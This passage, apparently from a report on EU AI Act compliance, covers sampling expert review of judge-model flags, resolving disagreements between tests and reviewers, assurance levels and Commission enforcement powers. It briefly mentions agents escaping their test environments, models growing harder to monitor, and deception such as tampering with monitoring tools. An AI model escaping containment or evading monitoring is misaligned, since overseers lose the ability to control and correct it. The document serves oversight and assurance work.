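So about 1.3 percent of the outputs break the rule. A provider would get 3 percent if it reported the judge model's flags, and 1.1 percent if experts checked only the flagged outputs, but it wouldn't know how many violations it had missed. Unlike a correction based on a judge model's past error rates, this method doesn't require those rates to hold for new outputs. At two minutes each, the 2,000 readings take about 67 hours, whereas reading everything would take more than 3,300.

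The unflagged outputs account for only a small part of the estimate but most of its uncertainty, because the judge model may have caught anywhere from two-thirds of the violations to nearly all of them. Most further expert time is therefore better spent on the unflagged outputs. If experts read another 1,000 of these and kept finding violations at the same rate, the range for the total would narrow by about a fifth, compared with less than a tenth for another 1,000 flagged outputs. Sampling more heavily from outputs that the judge almost flagged may also help, provided that the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

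Each of the three violations in the unflagged sample stands for about 65 outputs, so one mistaken verdict noticeably changes the result. At least two experts should independently judge those three and any borderline cases.

The count also treats all violations alike. For example, 180 of the 190 confirmed cases might repeat what a textbook explains, while the other ten contain working attack code. There would then be about 60 serious cases among the flagged outputs. If one of the three unflagged violations were also serious, the estimated number of serious cases would roughly double, although the overall rate would still be 1.3 percent.

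### When the tests and the reviewers disagree

Tests and reviews can each pass or fail a model, which gives four combinations:

| | Reviewers find the risk acceptable | Reviewers find the risk unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests passed** | Release the model, after checking that the tests and the review together cover every claim | Hold the release, try to reproduce the reviewers' finding, and add it to the tests |
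| **Tests failed** | Hold the release and find out why the tests failed; overrule them only if they were faulty | Don't release the model; add safeguards and assess it again |

Even when a model passes both automated testing and expert review, the provider should check how independent the two were. If the reviewers saw the test scores first, or if the tests and the review relied on the same few scenarios, their agreement adds little to the evidence of compliance.

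If the automated tests pass but the reviewers object, the provider should treat the reviewers' finding as correct until someone disproves it. When a tester has found a new kind of attack, even ten thousand clean test results don't count against the finding, because none of the tests tried that attack. If other experts can't reproduce the attack and can explain why it failed, the provider can go ahead, but it should keep the objection on record.

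The case of a failed test and a favourable review is harder. If experts could overrule any test, a company about to launch a product would probably find someone to reassure it. But if nobody could, a bug in a test could block a safe model. A fair rule is that reviewers may overrule a test by showing what is wrong with it, but not merely by thinking better of the model. They would have to meet four conditions:

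1. They identify a specific fault and demonstrate it in the logs.
2. The fault is big enough to explain the failure.
3. They apply the same correction to results that passed.
4. Someone with no stake in the launch approves the decision.

Suppose the safeguards test has a limit of 2 percent and the judge model flags 3 percent of outputs. The experts show that most of the flags are false alarms, and the corrected estimate is 1.3 percent, with a range that ends at 1.7 percent. They can reasonably overrule the failure because the whole range is below the limit. If the limit were 1.5 percent, the estimate would still be below it but the range would extend above it, so the failure should stand until the experts have read more outputs.

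Measure 8.1 of the Code describes one clear allocation of responsibility, in which at least one executive monitors systemic risk and isn't also responsible for research or products. This suggests that executive could approve such a decision, and they are a better choice than the head of product, who wants to launch the model.

When a provider overrules a test result, the record should include the original score, the fault in the test and the evidence for it, the corrected score, who agreed and disagreed, and what would reopen the question. The provider should also count how often it overrules failed tests and passed ones. If it overruled eight failed tests in a year but never questioned one that passed, a regulator could fairly suspect that it looks for faults only in tests its models fail.

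Reviewers have less freedom if a rule sets the pass mark. China's test requires 90 percent, so a service that scores 88 percent fails even if the experts judge it favorably. The provider must then correct the model, or the test if it is faulty, and run the test again. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a provider can't proceed if the model fails the provider's own acceptance criteria.

### How much review to keep over time

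Expert review of every decision quickly becomes too expensive for a widely used product, so a provider may want to reduce it in stages. Suppose an AI prescribes acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterward for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a bad prescription. If the physician finds no serious errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to 0.6 percent. During the second stage, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices. That risk is probably tolerable for acne treatment but wouldn't be for insulin.

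How well the weekly checks work depends on the sample size. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of seeing at least one error that week is 64 percent if the error rate has risen to 5 percent, but only 18 percent if it is 1 percent. A provider should decide what increase in the error rate it needs to detect before choosing the sample size. It can also add cases that are likely to go wrong, such as those that led to complaints.

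A count of patients is also a poor measure of their variety. The first 500 may include very few pregnant patients, for example, and some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. It would be safer to require a minimum number of reviewed cases from each such group before relaxing the checks, and to return to an earlier stage after a serious error or a major change to the model.

Providers of general-purpose models can do something similar by releasing a model in stages, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard. A provider might start with vetted users, have experts read a large share of the flagged conversations, and widen access if the experts find few problems.

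### What should trigger new tests

Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The table pairs the Code's examples of such grounds with invented cases and suggested responses:

| Ground for an update | Invented case | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per task | The model can now work on a task for eight hours instead of one | Rerun the hacking tests at the new setting and have testers repeat their most revealing cases |
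| People use the model differently or build it into new systems | A company adds it to software that runs hospital networks | Ask hospital security staff for new scenarios, then test the complete product |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | A competitor's agent escapes from its test environment | Have experts study how it escaped, then try the same route |
| Better methods appear, or the old tests turn out to predict real behaviour poorly | Outside researchers double the model's hacking score with a new prompt | Repeat the elicitation and recalculate the safety margin |
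| A condition that the provider named in the Model Report comes true | Hospitals now take ten days to install patches instead of four | Reopen the expert judgement, even though the test scores haven't changed |

If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If something else triggers the update, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time". Providers must also send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that haven't changed.

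Many updates are too small to count as material on their own, but they add up. A provider can keep a set of 200 cases that experts have already judged, run it after every update, and send the experts only the answers whose meaning has changed. The provider should compare the new answers with those from the last fully assessed version, because comparing them only with the previous version's might miss the combined effect of ten small changes in the same direction.

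Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for outside audits. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped being true. This is stricter than a fixed expiry date because a finding could lapse within days.

### How confident an outside assessor can be

An external report is more useful if it specifies how much confidence readers should have in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which mainly depend on how far the assessor has to take the company's word:

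| Level | Typical length | What an assessor might conclude | What the assessor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; staff who don't follow the written procedures | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the assessor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
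| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for determined cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year with enough investment, and that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

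These levels measure confidence in a conclusion, not safety, so an AAL-2 report could conclude that a model is dangerous. A provider could record the level in the uncertainty column of its evidence table. An external evaluation lasting 20 business days, the Code's guideline, would probably reach only AAL-1. It could support a claim about what testers found in the model, but not that the company always follows its own release procedure.

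### If the regulator doubts the file

A regulator's doubts may come from the Model Report or from other sources. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. For example, an engineer might report that the provider left four failed tests out of its file.

The Office will usually start by asking for documents and other information. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, either to assess compliance when the information it has obtained is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Before doing so, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the EU countries.

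The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the current procedure:

1. **Access.** The Commission issues a decision that specifies what access it needs, by what means and by when. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything that the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logs that would track its tests, which helps to keep the questions secret.
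2. **Experts.** The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, so it also looks at ties to competitors. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons.
3. **Urgent measures.** If the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and there appears to be an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings.
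4. **Proceedings.** Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.

Officials could test the evidence much more thoroughly with this kind of evaluation than with a document review. They could rerun the 40 hacking exercises, draw their own sample of the 97,000 unflagged outputs, and ask their own security experts to judge the hospital scenario. If they found 15 violations in 1,500 outputs instead of three, the provider's estimate of violations among the unflagged outputs would rise from 194 to 970.

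The Office can't do this for every model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July and that more than 30 providers received its first information requests. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

The case of the escaped agents shows how gradually the Commission uses its powers. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission was asking for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the Commission to escalate if necessary,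 from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

Providers can't rely on this slow pace. Twenty-one days isn't long enough to reconstruct why six testers accepted a risk two years earlier, especially if three of them have since left, so the provider needs to have the evidence table and written reasons already. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or five years after a continuing infringement ends. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total can't exceed ten years plus the length of any court case. A provider should therefore keep its test logs and reviewers' notes long after withdrawing the model.
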